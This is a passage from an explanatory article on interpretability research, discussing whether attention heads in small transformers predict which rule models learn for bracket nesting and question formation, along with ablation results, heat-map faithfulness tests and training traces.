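Li and colleagues tested the predictor on models that hadn't been used to fit it. They calculated the fraction of the time it ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where guessing would give 0.5.

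| What the prediction used | Random held-out models | Models with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that separate violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models trained in familiar ways, the training settings predicted behavior better than attention did. Attention became useful when those settings were new. General attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position of attention, predicted slightly better than the heads that researchers could interpret. Good predictions therefore don't prove that the interpretation of those heads is right.

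### When a predictive head works against the rule

Sign-matching attention predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though it made the models that had it less likely to do so. Li and colleagues found this by making attention uniform in every head at once. Accuracy on the new strings, measured by the nesting rule, fell in models with violation-detecting heads and rose in models with sign-matching heads. The result was similar when they changed one head at a time or replaced a head's pattern with its average.

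Li and colleagues got this result when they classified heads by their attention on the new strings. When they classified heads by attention on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy. The results may differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads changed on the new strings and consistently attended to violations there. The evidence that heads can work against the rule is therefore strongest for heads that keep their sign-matching pattern on new data.

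Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who removed heads and tested only on familiar data could easily have concluded that the heads didn't matter.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turned statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so a model can learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's. These two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the right question starts with "Does".

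A head counts as predictive here if it gives the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head, and 76% of those mostly followed the main-clause rule. Models with the head made up 85% of all the models that mostly followed the rule, which implies that about 53 models, or 67%, did so. Knowing that a model has the head therefore raises the estimated chance that it mostly follows the rule only from 67% to 76%. Without the head, the chance is about 40%. One likely reason for the modest gain is that a head that attends to the first auxiliary would also qualify, because familiar sentences don't distinguish the two.

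Ablating these heads had almost no effect. The average probability of choosing the main auxiliary changed by +0.002 or −0.007, depending on the method, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. In this task, the attention pattern helped predict what the models did, but there was no sign that the models needed it.

### Heat maps and training traces

To show that a heat map explains a particular output, researchers have to test that output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe two such tests. Removing the parts an explanation marks as important should change the result substantially, and removing the rest should not. They note that backup components can make the first test fail, as in the documents where several sentences gave the same answer.

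*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends finding influential words with saliency methods rather than attention, because saliency methods are designed to estimate how much each input token affects an output. That is good advice for that purpose, although Jain and Wallace caution that gradients aren't a perfect standard either.

A heat map can look good and still fail these tests. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It compared their heat maps with regions marked by radiologists, and covered small patches of each image to see which patches affected the answer. All of these models failed at least one of three tests, while classifiers trained specifically on X-rays passed all three. Only the covering test directly tests faithfulness, because a model can rely on a part of the image that no radiologist would mark.

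A training trace shows when an attention pattern formed across many sequences, not which words produced a given answer, so the shuffling experiments of 2019 don't refute claims based on it. Differences between trained models matter more, because a pattern that develops in one run may not develop in another that performs equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention varied across random seeds before judging their adversarial models, and training traces should be compared across seeds too.

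Researchers can use a trace as a clue to a mechanism, to help them choose which component to test by clamping. They could test whether a trace also predicts behaviour by recording it early in many runs and using it to forecast what other runs will do later. As in the bracket study, the forecast would have to be more accurate than one based on training settings alone.

Such forecasts could be useful because a model's rule for new data may still be changing after its accuracy on familiar data has levelled off. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings. Many one-layer models seemed to classify new strings by their first symbol for a while before switching to counting. Li and colleagues measured the predictive heads after training, so we don't yet know whether those heads appear early enough to predict a model's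 rule before the model settles on it.
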